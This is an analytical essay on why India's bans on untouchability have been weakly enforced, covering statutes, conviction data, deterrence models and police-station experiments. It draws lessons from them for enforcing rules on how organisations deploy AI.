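# When bans meet entrenched practice: India's caste laws and the enforcement of AI rules

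## India's bans on caste discrimination and the question they raise for AI rules

Caste is a system of hereditary groups, found across South Asia and most closely tied to Hinduism, in which birth fixes a person's rank and, traditionally, occupation. Its harshest part is untouchability, the practice of treating the people at the bottom as polluting and keeping them away from everyone else's water, food, temples and houses. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950. Parliament made practising it a crime in 1955 and added a much harsher statute in 1989, yet the forbidden practices have persisted in changed forms. India therefore has a long record of trying to make bans work against people who are used to the banned conduct and gain from it. Governments writing rules for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem.

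### What untouchability is, and who gains from it

Indian law uses the name Scheduled Castes for the castes that others treated as untouchable, because the state names them in official lists. Many of their members prefer the name Dalits. The religious rationale for untouchability is that handling carcasses, human waste or the dead makes a person impure, that children inherit the impurity, and that touch can pass it on. B. R. Ambedkar, who came from an untouchable family in western India and became law minister in the first government after independence, thought untouchability was most entrenched in the village. The historian Gandee (2015), in *Dr Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar and the Re-Interpretation of 'Untouchability'*, quotes his description of the village as two settlements, with "Touchables" living inside it and "Untouchables" outside.

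The field survey in the National Law School of India University's *Evaluation of the Protection of Civil Rights Act, 1955* covered caste discrimination in daily life. The researchers asked whether Dalits could draw water from the common well, enter the temple, wear sandals, or take a wedding procession through other castes' streets. They asked whether restaurants served Dalits outside, whether hosts gave them separate cups and plates, and whether people poured drinking water into Dalits' hands to avoid sharing a vessel. They also asked about employers who put wages on the floor to avoid touching a worker, and teachers who seated Dalit children at the back of the class.

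Ideas about purity do not explain all of this. The National Law School of India University points out that a rule against Dalits wearing bright clothes has no obvious link to pollution. Its researchers interpret such rules as a way to keep people down for economic, social or political gain.

The most obvious gain is labour, because untouchability supplied people who could not easily refuse work such as dragging away dead cattle. Gandee cites the anthropologist M. N. Srinivas, who found in the 1960s that Dalits in one Mysore village had begun to turn down such work, and that the friction came from upper castes who wanted them to continue. Land matters as much. In the debate on the *Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Bill* (1989) in the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, the welfare minister, Rajendra Kumari Bajpai, said that about 45 per cent of the Scheduled Caste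 population were landless labourers. She added that when the government did allot them plots, stronger neighbours often seized the land or kept occupying it.

Status is harder to measure but may be the most stubborn of these interests, because even low castes have some to lose. Ambedkar called the system "graded inequality". He argued that a caste near the bottom would rather put up with contempt from above than join the untouchables in ending the hierarchy, since it would lose the one group it outranks. If he was right, a ban on untouchability threatens the status of many people who are themselves poor.

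### From Article 17 to the 2015 amendment

India had rules against caste discrimination before it had a constitution. In 1858 the Government of Bombay declared the schools it fully funded open to all classes, but an inquiry in 1915 found that officials were not enforcing the policy. In 1938 Madras made it an offence to discriminate against untouchables at wells, shops and restaurants, and most other provinces had similar laws by 1950.

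Article 17 of the constitution states that untouchability "is abolished and its practice in any form is forbidden", and that enforcing any disability arising from it is an offence. It does not specify who can complain, who enforces the ban or what the penalty is; another article left the punishments to Parliament. It also does not define untouchability. Two members of the assembly that drafted the constitution worried that the ban might cover isolating people with contagious diseases, but the assembly did not change the text. The courts later supplied a definition. In *Jai Singh And Anr. vs Union Of India (Uoi) And Ors* (1993), the Rajasthan High Court followed an earlier ruling that the inverted commas around the word in Article 17 point to the practice as it developed historically in India, not to literal touching. Ambedkar had wanted a wider clause abolishing every privilege of rank or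 birth. The assembly declined, so the ban covered untouchability and left caste itself lawful.

The Untouchability (Offences) Act of 1955 turned the article into a list of crimes. Parliament of India's *The Protection of Civil Rights (PCR) Act, 1955* (1955), as the statute was later renamed, punishes anyone who bars a person, on the ground of untouchability, from a temple open to others of the same religion or from using a well, road, shop, hospital or the utensils in a public restaurant. The offences are cognizable, meaning anyone may report one and the police can investigate without a magistrate's order. Because motive could have been hard to prove, the Act requires courts to presume that untouchability was the ground whenever the victim belongs to a Scheduled Caste, unless the accused proves otherwise.

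In other respects the original law was mild. It set no minimum sentence, judges could let offenders off with a small fine, and a complainant could "compound" the offence, meaning settle with the accused and end the case. A government committee led by L. Elayaperumal reported in 1969 that complainants faced pressure to settle. Of the thirty police personnel it interviewed, fifteen knew that the Act existed and only two could show any knowledge of its contents.

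Parliament responded in 1976 with an amendment that renamed the law the Protection of Civil Rights Act (the Civil Rights Act from here on) and ended settlements. A first offence now brought one to six months in prison plus a fine of 100 to 500 rupees, and a third offence up to two years. The government deliberately kept the minimum penalty low. The minister in charge of the bill argued that if first offenders faced heavy sentences, courts would find some doubt and acquit them. The amendment also required state governments to make sure that people could use their rights, and made public servants who wilfully neglected an investigation liable as abettors. However, a court can take up such a charge only if the government that employs the official approves, which weakens the threat.

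The Elayaperumal committee had strongly recommended a civil route in which district boards would hear victims' claims outside the police and the criminal courts. The amended Act created no such boards, and victims still depended on the police to start a case and on prosecutors to pursue it.

By 1989 lawmakers' concern had shifted from the old exclusions to the violence Dalits faced when they defied them. Bajpai told the Lok Sabha that schooling and better incomes were reaching the Scheduled Castes and that some higher-caste groups would not tolerate the change. She described a village where upper-caste residents chased a Dalit wedding party and razed the community's houses after the bridegroom rode a horse through the streets. She conceded that ordinary criminal law probably covered many of these offences already, but argued that the difference in degree called for a different kind of law.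 The bill's official statement of reasons linked the violence to Dalits resisting untouchability, asking for the legal minimum wage or refusing forced labour. According to Firstpost, the statement judged both the Civil Rights Act and the penal code inadequate. Parliament was legislating against backlash, meaning resistance provoked by a rule or by the gains of the people it protects.

*The Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989* (Parliament of India, 1989), or the Atrocities Act, protects both Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the officially listed tribal communities. Only someone who belongs to neither group can commit its main offences. The original list had fifteen, including forcing a person to eat something obnoxious, seizing land, compelling unpaid labour and fouling a water source. The penalty was six months to five years in prison and a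 fine. As before, anyone could report an offence and the police had to act on it. But cases now went to designated special courts with their own prosecutors, and the accused could no longer get anticipatory bail, an order obtained before arrest that guarantees release. The Civil Rights Act stayed in force and remained the more natural charge for simply refusing someone access to a well, because the 1989 list did not name such a refusal, although its clauses on water rights and access to public places might have covered it.

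The next large change was Parliament of India's *Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Amendment Act, 2015* (2015), in force from January 2016, which raised the number of offences from fifteen to twenty-nine. The list now names obstructing a Dalit at a well, tap or temple, imposing a boycott, and stopping a Dalit from riding a horse in a wedding procession. The amendment left the penalty range unchanged and mainly addressed enforcement. States must set up special courts that try only offences under the Act, or designate an existing court where cases are few. The Hindu singled out the new definition of "wilful negligence" by public servants, which covers their duties from the registration of a complaint onward. An officer who wilfully fails to register a complaint, or to either file charges within sixty days or explain the delay in writing, faces six months to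 a year in prison, but only if an administrative enquiry recommends the charge. Victims gained rights to protection, to travel expenses and to a hearing on bail and sentence. A further amendment in 2018, which followed a Supreme Court ruling, abolished preliminary enquiries before registration.

### One complaint about a well

Each of these laws depends on an enforcement chain, the steps that lead from a violation to a penalty: detection or complaint, registration, investigation, charge, trial and sanction. A hypothetical case shows how much people who live with the practice must do at each step.

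Suppose that men of a landowning caste turn a Dalit woman away from the public well in her village. No inspector watches wells, so the men face no penalty unless somebody reports them. She may be reluctant to do so because her family may well work their fields. She may also expect little help from the police. *Atrocities on Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes* (2005), by the parliamentary Committee on the Welfare of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, found that people from these groups generally avoided reporting crimes to escape police harassment and long delays in court.

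Sometimes the offender is the local authority. Gandee recounts a 1976 newspaper report about Sarkolia, a village near Pandharpur, where the elected village head fined two Dalits 500 rupees each for entering the temple and offering a coconut to the deity. Nobody complained to the police until the Dalit Panthers, a militant organisation from Bombay, took up the matter. The police then arrested the head and his deputy. Later that year Parliament set the maximum fine for a first offence under the Civil Rights Act at 500 rupees, the same amount the head had charged each Dalit.

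If the woman goes to the police station, the officer in charge must write down her account, read it back to her, register it as a first information report (the document that opens a criminal case) and give her a copy. The officer's choice of statute matters because, for a first offender, the same refusal carries at most six months in prison under the Civil Rights Act and at least six months under the Atrocities Act. In the Supreme Court of India's *National Campaign on Dalit Human Rights & Ors. Versus Union of India*, a case that Dalit organisations filed in 2006, the petitioners asked for action against police who left reports unregistered or registered them improperly, filed charges late, or gave the investigation to an officer below the required rank. These are a litigant's allegations, but they concern failures that occur well before a judge sees the case.

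The investigator then needs witnesses from among the woman's neighbours, who have to consider how their own landlords and customers will react. At trial the law gives her some help. If the accused knew her family, the court presumes that he knew her caste, and the trial should end within two months of the charge sheet "as far as possible". But the statute cannot make a judge believe her. The Elayaperumal committee found that judges often discounted Dalit witnesses as interested parties and did not apply the same doubt to caste Hindus. It also found that the longer a case lasted, the less likely a conviction became.

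A violation ends in a penalty only if the case gets through every step of enforcement, so the chances at each step multiply. To use invented figures, if a case had a seven-in-ten chance of getting through each of five steps, only about one violation in six would end in a penalty, even if nobody involved were especially corrupt or lazy. A longer maximum sentence would not change the outcome for the five in six violations that go unpunished.

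### The question for AI rules

An AI deployment rule governs how a person or organisation may use an AI system in its own work. The deployer is whoever uses the system, such as an employer that ranks job applicants with scoring software, and the vendor is whoever makes or sells it. Some deployment rules ban a use outright, as several American cities have done with police use of face recognition. Others allow a use only if the deployer meets stated conditions, as New York City's law on hiring algorithms does.

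The comparison with India concerns how enforcement works and does not equate the wrongs. Untouchability is hereditary degradation, often backed by violence, and an unfair score from a hiring program is not a small version of it. The two cases are similar in the position of the people the rule restrains. Many deployers save money or labour through the restricted practice, and it may be part of their routine before the rule takes effect. Penalties also depend on a similar chain of steps, and the first is sometimes harder with AI because a rejected applicant, unlike the woman turned away from the well, may never learn that software had a part in the decision.

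So what makes such a rule hold when deployers profit from the practice and are used to it? There are four rival explanations.

- Bans fail because punishment is too unlikely, so that breaking the rule still pays.
- Bans fail when they outrun custom, because neighbours, witnesses and officials will not help to punish what they regard as normal.
- A ban can change custom even when the state seldom enforces it, by altering what people think others approve of.
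- Bans hold when the people they protect have the power to press them, through money, organisation, votes or a right to sue.

The woman's silence fits more than one of these. She may stay home because she expects no conviction, because the whole village, including the constable, thinks the men were within their rights, or because she cannot afford to lose the work they give her. These reasons call for quite different remedies. Faster courts help if she expects no conviction but do little if she depends on the men for work, in which case land or a legal fund would probably do more.

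## How the two Indian statutes have been enforced since 1955

Indian police and courts have almost stopped using the Civil Rights Act. Police now open more than 60,000 cases a year under the Atrocities Act. In recent years, about 95% of the cases before the courts under that Act were still undecided at the end of each year.

### The decline of the Civil Rights Act

In 1962 Parliament's Estimates Committee concluded that the older law had not been effective. According to the National Law School of India University, the committee thought there were too few police to detect offences and that Dalits who depended on caste Hindus for a living hesitated to report them. In a 1972 debate on amending the law, some members of parliament blamed reluctant police for how few cases were registered. B. R. Shukla, a member who opposed the bill's heavier sentences, argued that Parliament first needed to know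 how many people the courts had convicted and whether those people had reoffended. He saw no case for new penalties if the government had not properly applied the existing ones.

Registrations under the Protection of Civil Rights Act dropped sharply in the 1990s. The ministry in charge of the law counted 453 cases in 2005, more than a third of them in the state of Jharkhand. The total was 148 in 2010, 74 in 2011 and 64 in 2012, according to Business Standard's *9.6 pc conviction rate under PCR Act in 2012* (2014). It rose to 87 in 2013 and 102 in 2014, according to the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment's *Report u/s 15 A (4) of the Protection of Civil Rights Act*. By 2020 it had fallen to 25. In 2022 there were 13 cases nationwide, according to The Leaflet's *More than 97 percent ‘untouchability’ cases remain pending, majority result in acquittal*.

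Convictions also declined, from 21.5% of the cases decided in 2010 to 6.3% in 2014. In 2022 the courts decided 31 cases and convicted in one. Amar Ujala's *देशभर में छुआछूत के 891 मुकदमे लंबित* (2026) reported 891 cases still pending, half of them in Uttar Pradesh. The government was more active in publicity. In 2014, when the courts convicted in four cases, its Song and Drama Division put on 4,476 programmes of theatre, song and puppetry about ending untouchability.

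Changes in what local police record seem to explain the fall in registered cases better than a decline in untouchability does. Of the 648 Dalits surveyed by the National Law School of India University, 491 said that untouchability had declined, but registered cases halved between 2010 and 2011 and rose again by 2014, which is too fast for a change in custom. The differences between places also look more like differences in police recording than in how people behave. Puducherry, a small coastal territory, registered 20 of the country's 64 cases in 2012, and two years later 25 states and territories, including Uttar Pradesh, registered none.

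Fear and ignorance of the law keep the number of complaints low, but both were already present in the 1960s, so they are a weaker explanation for why the number has fallen.

A shift to the Atrocities Act fits the timing best. Victims had good reasons to prefer that law because, unlike the Civil Rights Act, it gives the accused no right to bail, and it provides compensation, which ranged from 25,000 to 200,000 rupees at the time of the study. The National Law School of India University found that politicians who accompanied victims to the police station usually insisted on the newer law. Some activists in Andhra Pradesh alleged that the police tried to use the older law to cheat complainants. The 2015 amendment, which added obstruction at wells and temples to the Atrocities Act, probably removed much of the remaining reason to use the Civil Rights Act.

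Some conduct fits only the older law, so it can go unpunished when police switch to the newer one. In a Delhi case from 2001, the accused had abused the complainant inside a house. The High Court threw out the charge under the Atrocities Act, which covered only insults "within public view", but let the Civil Rights Act charge go ahead. If the police had used the newer statute alone, no charge would have survived. The totals also do not show whether the police now prosecute most refusals at wells under the Atrocities Act or do not prosecute them at all.

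### Between the complaint and the verdict

The National Law School of India University's evaluation is useful mainly for its findings about individual cases. Its researchers chose six states from different parts of India. In five of them, they picked the district with the most recorded untouchability cases and the one with the fewest. West Bengal had registered no cases for several years, so they chose districts there by the size of the Dalit population. They then picked two villages in each district, which gave 24 villages and 648 Dalit respondents. They also interviewed 29 police personnel, 16 Dalit leaders, 11 judges and 11 prosecutors.

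Sorting districts by the number of registered cases does not reliably separate places with more untouchability from places with less, because a district with many cases may simply have police who are more willing to register them. The groups of officials are also small, and nine of the eleven prosecutors worked in Uttar Pradesh. I trust the survey more as evidence of what goes wrong in cases than of how often it goes wrong.

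Only about half of the Dalit respondents, 318 of 648, knew of any legislation against untouchability. All 110 in Andhra Pradesh did, compared with 4 of 82 in West Bengal, although each state had its own interviewers, which may explain some of the gap. Eight of the 29 police personnel did not know what the Civil Rights Act provides.

A complaint can fail at registration because it omits a detail the complainant had no reason to think important. The Civil Rights Act does not require complainants to state their caste, but courts have read that requirement into it. In a 2006 case from Maharashtra, a man complained that the accused had abused him by his caste name and beaten his wife. The police form recorded his caste, but his own statement did not, and the court quashed the case.

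Investigations fail in similar ways. The rules under the Atrocities Act require a deputy superintendent of police or a more senior officer to investigate these cases. In 2000 the High Court in Andhra Pradesh quashed a charge sheet because a lower-ranking inspector had investigated the case. In Karnataka, a deputy superintendent raided a tea shop and found coconut-shell utensils set aside for Dalits. The evidence was clear, but the police filed the charges late and a magistrate dropped the case. The High Court revived it in 1991.

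Many cases collapse at trial because witnesses turn hostile, meaning they go back on what they told the police. All eleven prosecutors and six of the eleven judges said this led to acquittals. The reasons they heard most often were money and a settlement between the parties, followed by delay. In the early 1990s, the Home Ministry told a parliamentary committee that witnesses stayed away because a day in court cost them a day's wages. The Atrocities Act provides for their expenses, but judges told the researchers the money arrived months later.

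Nine of the eleven prosecutors said cases still ended in settlements despite the 1976 ban. In 1985 a court in Tamil Nadu approved the practice, reasoning that the Act would work better if willing parties could make peace. This reasoning ignores the pressure that had led to the ban.

Even a conviction may bring little punishment. In a Tamil Nadu case, a man insulted and sexually threatened the president of a Dalit welfare association. The trial court sentenced him to three months in prison. An appeal court called this "harsh and excessive" and substituted a fine of 300 rupees, although the law required at least one month in prison. The Madras High Court then imposed the one-month minimum and a fine of 100 rupees.

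### Cases under the Atrocities Act

The police registered 65,664 crimes against the two protected groups in 2024. Deccan Herald reports 55,698 against Scheduled Castes, down 3.6% from 2023, and 9,966 against Scheduled Tribes, down 23.1%. Nearly all of these fall under the Atrocities Act. In 2022, the crime bureau's total for Scheduled Castes was thirteen higher than the Atrocities Act total, matching the number of Civil Rights Act cases that year.

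The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Atrocities Against Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, contains the fullest official series. The table shows its figures for Scheduled Castes, plus a column for decided cases calculated from the convictions and the conviction rate.

| Year | Registered | Charge sheets filed | Decided (calculated) | Convictions | Conviction rate | Pending at year end |
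|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 42,539 | 34,585 | about 12,000 | 3,420 | 28.6% | 172,794 |
| 2019 | 45,948 | 34,741 | about 12,500 | 4,007 | 32.1% | 190,345 |
| 2020 | 50,268 | 39,127 | about 7,600 | 3,241 | 42.5% | 221,798 |
| 2021 | 50,879 | 41,719 | about 10,100 | 3,640 | 36.0% | 253,301 |
| 2022 | 57,569 | 45,815 | about 16,500 | 5,629 | 34.1% | 282,428 |

Registrations rose by 35% in four years, which could mean more crime or more reporting. The Ministry of Home Affairs credits better reporting, citing public awareness, easier access to the police, police training and the offences added in 2015. These explanations are plausible, but officials tend to treat a fall as good news too. Rajasthan's government attributed a 28% drop in registrations between 2023 and 2025 to stricter enforcement, according to Prokerala's *Rajasthan reports decline in SC/ST atrocity cases* (2026). If a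 rise is taken to show that victims trust the police and a fall that the police have deterred offenders, no change in registrations could count against the government.

Telangana shows why a fall in registered cases is hard to interpret. In September 2026 officials told the chief minister that registrations had gradually declined over five years, according to The Siasat Daily's *SC/ST atrocity cases declining in Telangana* (2026). Ten days later, *Only 32 convicted in 9102 SC/ST atrocity cases in Telangana* (Kirmani, 2026) reported figures from the state's commission for the two groups, covering 2023 to 2026. Fewer people may be committing these crimes, or victims may have noticed how rarely anyone is convicted and stopped going to the police.

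Changes in how crime is recorded add to the uncertainty. Total recorded crime in India fell by 6% in 2024, and The Wire reports that the crime bureau linked the drop to the replacement of the penal code. Some differences between states are too large to be explained by differences in behaviour. West Bengal has the country's second-largest Scheduled Caste population, yet it registered 104 cases in 2022, compared with 15,368 in Uttar Pradesh.

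Serious crimes are a better guide because they are harder to hide. In 2022, recorded murders under the Act exceeded 1,000 for the fourth year running, according to *Caste–crimes* (Geetha Vani and Sukumar, 2025), written for the Citizens Vigilance and Monitoring Committee, a campaigning group that audits the government's reports. The paper also notes that in ten states rape is the most frequently recorded crime against Scheduled Caste women, while attempted rape hardly appears. Attempts and lesser assaults are surely more common than that, so the police are probably missing or not recording a great many of them.

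The police usually send registered cases to court. They filed charges in 82% of the Scheduled Caste cases they completed in 2024, according to Rediff's *Delhi's Crime Rate Against Scheduled Castes Lower Than National Average* (2026). Most cases that visibly fail do so later, through delay or acquittal.

The conviction rate is a poor measure of those losses. It was highest in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when the courts decided the fewest cases and convicted in the fewest. By 2024 it had fallen back to about 33%, with 95% of cases pending, according to Jarwal's *What the NCRB 2024 Data Says About the Lives of Dalit Women*. SCC Online's *More Convictions, Fewer Arrests* (2026) reports that the number of convictions rose sharply that year. The courts can therefore convict many more people without the rate improving.

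In 2021, courts convicted in 34% of the Scheduled Caste cases they decided (2,848 of 8,476), but in only 1.3% of the 214,544 such cases before them. The rates differ because of delay, as the courts decided only 4% of their caseload that year. These figures come from the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment's *Report of the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities)* (2022), whose series is somewhat narrower than the one in the table.

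The chance that an offender will eventually be convicted lies between the two percentages. The 1.3% is too low because pending cases may still end in conviction, and the 34% is too high because it leaves out unreported offences and cases that the police closed. Comparing convictions with new registrations gives a figure of roughly one in ten for 2022. At the 2021 pace, the courts would need 25 years to clear their caseload, even if no new cases arrived.

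### Whether officials did their own part

Both statutes also give governments duties, which they have often met only on paper. By 2021, 25 states had designated existing courts as special courts under the Atrocities Act, but only 11 had set up courts that hear only cases under the Act. These exclusive courts covered 176 districts, down from 193 the year before. Designating a court as special can change very little. Bihar complied with the equivalent provision of the Civil Rights Act by declaring all its additional district and sessions courts to be special. A parliamentary committee had complained in 1993 that there was nothing special about such courts, since they had no prosecutors or police of their own.

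Chief ministers are supposed to convene state monitoring committees every January and July. Most states told the central government in 2014 that they had set up their committees, but Geetha Vani and Sukumar count only 9 of the 72 required meetings in 2021. They also calculate that states appealed against just 3% of acquittals that year. Under the Civil Rights Act, states are meant to identify areas where untouchability is common. Three had done so by 2004, and none declared any in 2022.

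Relief for victims is harder to assess. Central funding for the two Acts grew from about 1.5 billion rupees in 2014–15 to 6.1 billion in 2021–22. Yet Geetha Vani and Sukumar estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible victims of murder, rape and arson between 2017 and 2022 received an emergency grant the central government had promised. These are campaigners' figures and call for some caution. Their backlog figure of 40,802 cases, for instance, is far below the official total and seems to cover Scheduled Tribes only. The count of meetings is easier to trust because it comes from the government's annual reports.

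This machinery seems to have mattered less than its designers hoped. Geetha Vani and Sukumar found that Uttar Pradesh had no special police stations, had identified no areas prone to atrocities and had held one state committee meeting in thirty years. Yet its reported conviction rate for Scheduled Caste cases was 76% in 2021 and 80% in 2022. The 2022 rate was 23% in Madhya Pradesh, which had special police stations in 51 of its 52 districts by 2014, and 1.4% in Karnataka.

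Uttar Pradesh is large enough to shift the national conviction rate. In the rest of India, the rate was about 20% in both 2018 and 2022, so the national improvement between those years came entirely from Uttar Pradesh.

It is not clear why Uttar Pradesh's conviction rate is as high as 80%. A government list reproduced by the National Law School of India University names exclusive special courts in forty of the state's districts, more than in any other state. But Karnataka and Gujarat also have such courts and convict in very few cases. Uttar Pradesh's prosecutors may have become much better, its courts may be deciding the strongest cases first, or the state may be counting differently. The prosecutors who told the National Law School of India University about hostile witnesses and settlements came mostly from Uttar Pradesh, which makes the high rate even more surprising.

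Even if Uttar Pradesh's conviction rate is accurate, its rise from 55% to 80% between 2018 and 2022 did not reduce the number of registered Scheduled Caste cases, which grew by 31%. More victims may have come forward because they expected a conviction, or offenders may have paid little attention to the courts. Nearly 76,000 cases were still pending in the state at the end of 2022, so most of the people accused there were still waiting for a verdict.

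## The view that bans fail because punishment is too unlikely

Few people who turn a Dalit away from a well ever face a judge. According to the first of the four explanations, this is enough to explain India's record, because the statutes are sound but the state fails to enforce them. The text of the Atrocities Act supports this view, since it already includes minimum sentences, special courts and a bar on anticipatory bail. It is hard to see what another amendment would add.

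Evidence of poor enforcement is easy to find. A survey of three districts in Karnataka found that about 22% of the atrocity cases registered in 2023 had ended in acquittal and only 0.2% of those acquittals were appealed, according to Deccan Herald's *Appeal rate just 0.2% for acquittals under SC/ST Atrocities Act*. The study recommended reviewing prosecutors every January and July, which the rules under the Act already require. The Supreme Court has worried more about false complaints, and once barred the police from arresting a public servant under the Act without the employer's written permission. The Wire's *Not Just Misuse of SC/ST Act* responded that bad investigation and prosecution could explain the low conviction rate just as well as false complaints could.

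### The offender's calculation

The economist Gary Becker gave this view its standard form. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, but their costs and benefits differ. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money and p the chance of conviction, the expected utility is

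EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Becker includes psychic income in Y, the gain from an offence, so Y covers both cheap labour and the standing a landowner keeps by sending Dalits away from the well. Someone indifferent to risk will offend if the gain is larger than p × f, the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. A company could make the same calculation about the fine for a banned use of AI.

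The chance of conviction is itself a product of the steps in the enforcement chain. Suppose that half of victims complain, the police register a third of the complaints, they file charges in 80% of the registered cases, and a third of those end in conviction. Then

p = 1/2 × 1/3 × 4/5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.044

In a hypothetical 1,000 violations, 500 lead to a complaint, about 167 to a registered case, 133 to charges and 44 to a conviction. The charging and conviction rates are close to the national ones, but the complaint and registration rates are guesses. If each conviction brought six months in prison, the minimum under the Atrocities Act, offenders would serve an average of about eight days per offence.

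Doubling the sentence has the same effect on p × f as doubling any one of these chances, but some of the chances have more room to rise than others. The police already charge 80% of registered cases, so charging all of them would raise p by only a quarter, whereas the chance of registration could triple.

Becker noted that people with experience of the courts think certain punishment deters more than severe punishment, and he quoted a British judge to that effect. His explanation was that offenders tend to like risk, and people who like risk mind a small chance of a heavy penalty less than a large chance of a light one. He also saw that governments are drawn to severity because making punishment more certain means spending more on police, judges and juries. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very harshly.

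In India, heavier penalties seem to make conviction less likely, though that argument treats the two as independent. The minister who kept the 1976 penalties low feared that courts would acquit rather than impose heavy ones, and police may avoid bringing charges for the same reason. Jaffrelot's *Dalits Still Left Out* (2016) says that on average only a third of atrocity cases were registered under the Atrocities Act, and blames police reluctance on the severity of its penalties. Human Rights Watch's *IX. Article 6*, a chapter on legal remedies, cites Dalit campaigners who found that police deliberately downplayed charges and used the ordinary penal code, which denied victims the relief money they were due. By 2022 nearly all recorded crimes against Scheduled Castes fell under the Act, so either the police have changed their practice or the downgraded cases no longer appear in the count.

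The table shows how much this reluctance could matter, using the invented figures above.

| Change | Chance of conviction | Sentence | Expected time in prison per offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 6 months | 8 days |
| Sentence doubles, officials behave as before | 4.4% | 12 months | 16 days |
| Sentence doubles, registration and conviction each fall from a third to a quarter | 2.5% | 12 months | 9 days |
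| Registration rises from a third to 80%, sentence unchanged | 10.7% | 6 months | 19 days |

A fairly small retreat by police and judges wipes out almost the whole effect of the longer sentence.

The calculation leaves out delay and the risk of arrest. Delay weakens the threat of punishment, because a prison term ten years away frightens people less than one next month. The risk of arrest adds to the threat. Becker mentions that his model could include the burden of arrests and trials that end without a conviction, and under the Atrocities Act that burden is heavy because the accused cannot get anticipatory bail. In the example, about 17% of offenders would face a registered case and possibly jail, though only 4% would be convicted. Registration is therefore the most valuable step to fix, which may be why the accused and their friends put so much pressure on victims and police at that point.

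### Making officials liable for inaction

If p is low because officials do nothing, the obvious remedy is to punish them for it. Parliament included this remedy in the Atrocities Act from the start. In an answer to the Lok Sabha (1990), just over six months after the Act came into force, the welfare minister, Ram Vilas Paswan, listed punishment for public servants who neglect their duties among its main features. Section 4, which sets out this punishment, exempts officials who belong to a Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe.

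Becker's condition also applies to police officers. An officer who ignores a complaint saves work and avoids a quarrel with local landowners. The clause will change that decision only if the officer thinks they are reasonably likely to be prosecuted for it.

For most of the law's history, Section 4 has not been enforced against officials. In 2012 two members of parliament asked how many cases the states had registered against officials for wilful neglect in each of the previous five years. The government had figures for only two of those years. According to the Lok Sabha's *Atrocities Against Dalits* (2012), 32 states and territories reported no such cases in 2009 and 2010. Police registered about 66,000 cases under the Act involving Scheduled Castes in the same two years. In a 2006 petition, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, Dalit organisations had already asked the Supreme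 Court to order status reports on cases against "erring officials" under Section 4.

The clause is rarely used, but in 2024 police in Bihar used it against the former chief of Raghunathpur police station and an officer who had investigated a 2022 case there. Both asked the Patna High Court to quash the charge.

A dispute in Delhi shows how hard it is for a victim to use the clause. In April 2018 a man complained to the Fatehpur Beri police station about six people, alleging offences under the Atrocities Act. The police registered no case, so he asked a magistrate to order one, and the magistrate refused. He then accused both the station chief and the magistrate of neglecting their duties. The Delhi High Court ordered proceedings against the station chief, but the Supreme Court of India set that order aside in May 2024. The Delhi Police Academy's *The Law Ledger* (2024) explains that the Act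 requires a recommendation from an administrative enquiry, and that the judges held courts cannot bypass this requirement. The case against the station chief failed because his own administration had not recommended it.

The Supreme Court described this condition as a safeguard against arbitrary prosecution, with some justification, since without it any disappointed complainant could tie up an officer in court. But it also requires a complaint about an officer to go through a separate enforcement process, in which the administration decides whether the case can begin. The penalty may make approval less likely, because senior officers who would readily move a lazy subordinate to a dull posting may hesitate to send him to prison for at least six months.

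### Two experiments in police stations

Milder pressure has worked better. The best evidence is a randomised trial in 162 police stations serving almost 8 million people, reported in *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021). The paper found that officers had a reason to turn complainants away. Superiors judged stations by crime rates based on registered cases, so a station that refused complaints looked safer.

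Senior officers chose four reforms to test: a freeze on transfers, a rota of duties with regular days off, civilian observers in the station, and training. The researchers added a fifth, sending people posing as crime victims to report invented offences, mostly petty thefts such as a stolen phone or suitcase. If the police agreed to open a case, the visitor admitted the deception before they could do so. If they refused, a supervisor telephoned afterwards to do the same. Each station received about five visits, in random order, and the officers knew nobody would pass the results to their superiors.

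Police agreed to register only 48% of the complaints on the first visit, but close to 75% after five visits. The visitors thought that in only 3% of cases had police probably realized they were posing as complainants, and allowing for suspicion did not change the result. The prospect of being watched was apparently enough to make police register more complaints, even with no penalty attached.

Three of the four official reforms achieved little. Civilian observers were present only about a tenth of the times they were supposed to be, although the visitors' books were usually full. Stations reported giving days off, but by the fifth inspection their constables had waited as long for one as constables elsewhere. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible forms a rule requires but changes its conduct little. Banerjee and colleagues think station chiefs undermined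 reforms that reduced their authority. Training worked better. Victims were more satisfied where more staff had taken it, but it had no clear effect on arrests, and retired officers who graded the case files saw no improvement in the investigations.

A second trial tested whether help desks for women could improve how police serve them. In *Policing in patriarchy*, Sukhtankar, Kruks-Wisner and Mangla studied 180 police stations in Madhya Pradesh that together serve 23.4 million people. They randomly assigned 61 stations to an ordinary desk and 59 to a desk run by a female officer, and left the other 60 unchanged. Stations with desks got a private room or cubicle, written procedures, training, monitoring and some outreach to local women's groups.

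Over eleven months, stations with desks recorded 4.4 criminal cases a month for crimes against women, compared with 3.8 at stations without desks, according to J-PAL's *Improving Policing in the Midst of Patriarchy* (2022). The evidence for this 14% rise is only moderately strong (p = 0.08). All of it came from stations where women ran the desks, which recorded 26% more of these cases. Civil reports of domestic violence rose to 1.5 a month whether or not women ran the desk, while police at stations without desks hardly ever filed them.

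The trial found no significant change in arrests, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a fall of about 17% or a rise of about 32%. The number of women who came to the police did not increase either. *Institutional Recognition* (Kruks-Wisner, Mangla and Sukhtankar, 2025), a follow-up based on four years of fieldwork, reports that the cases the desks registered often failed in court.

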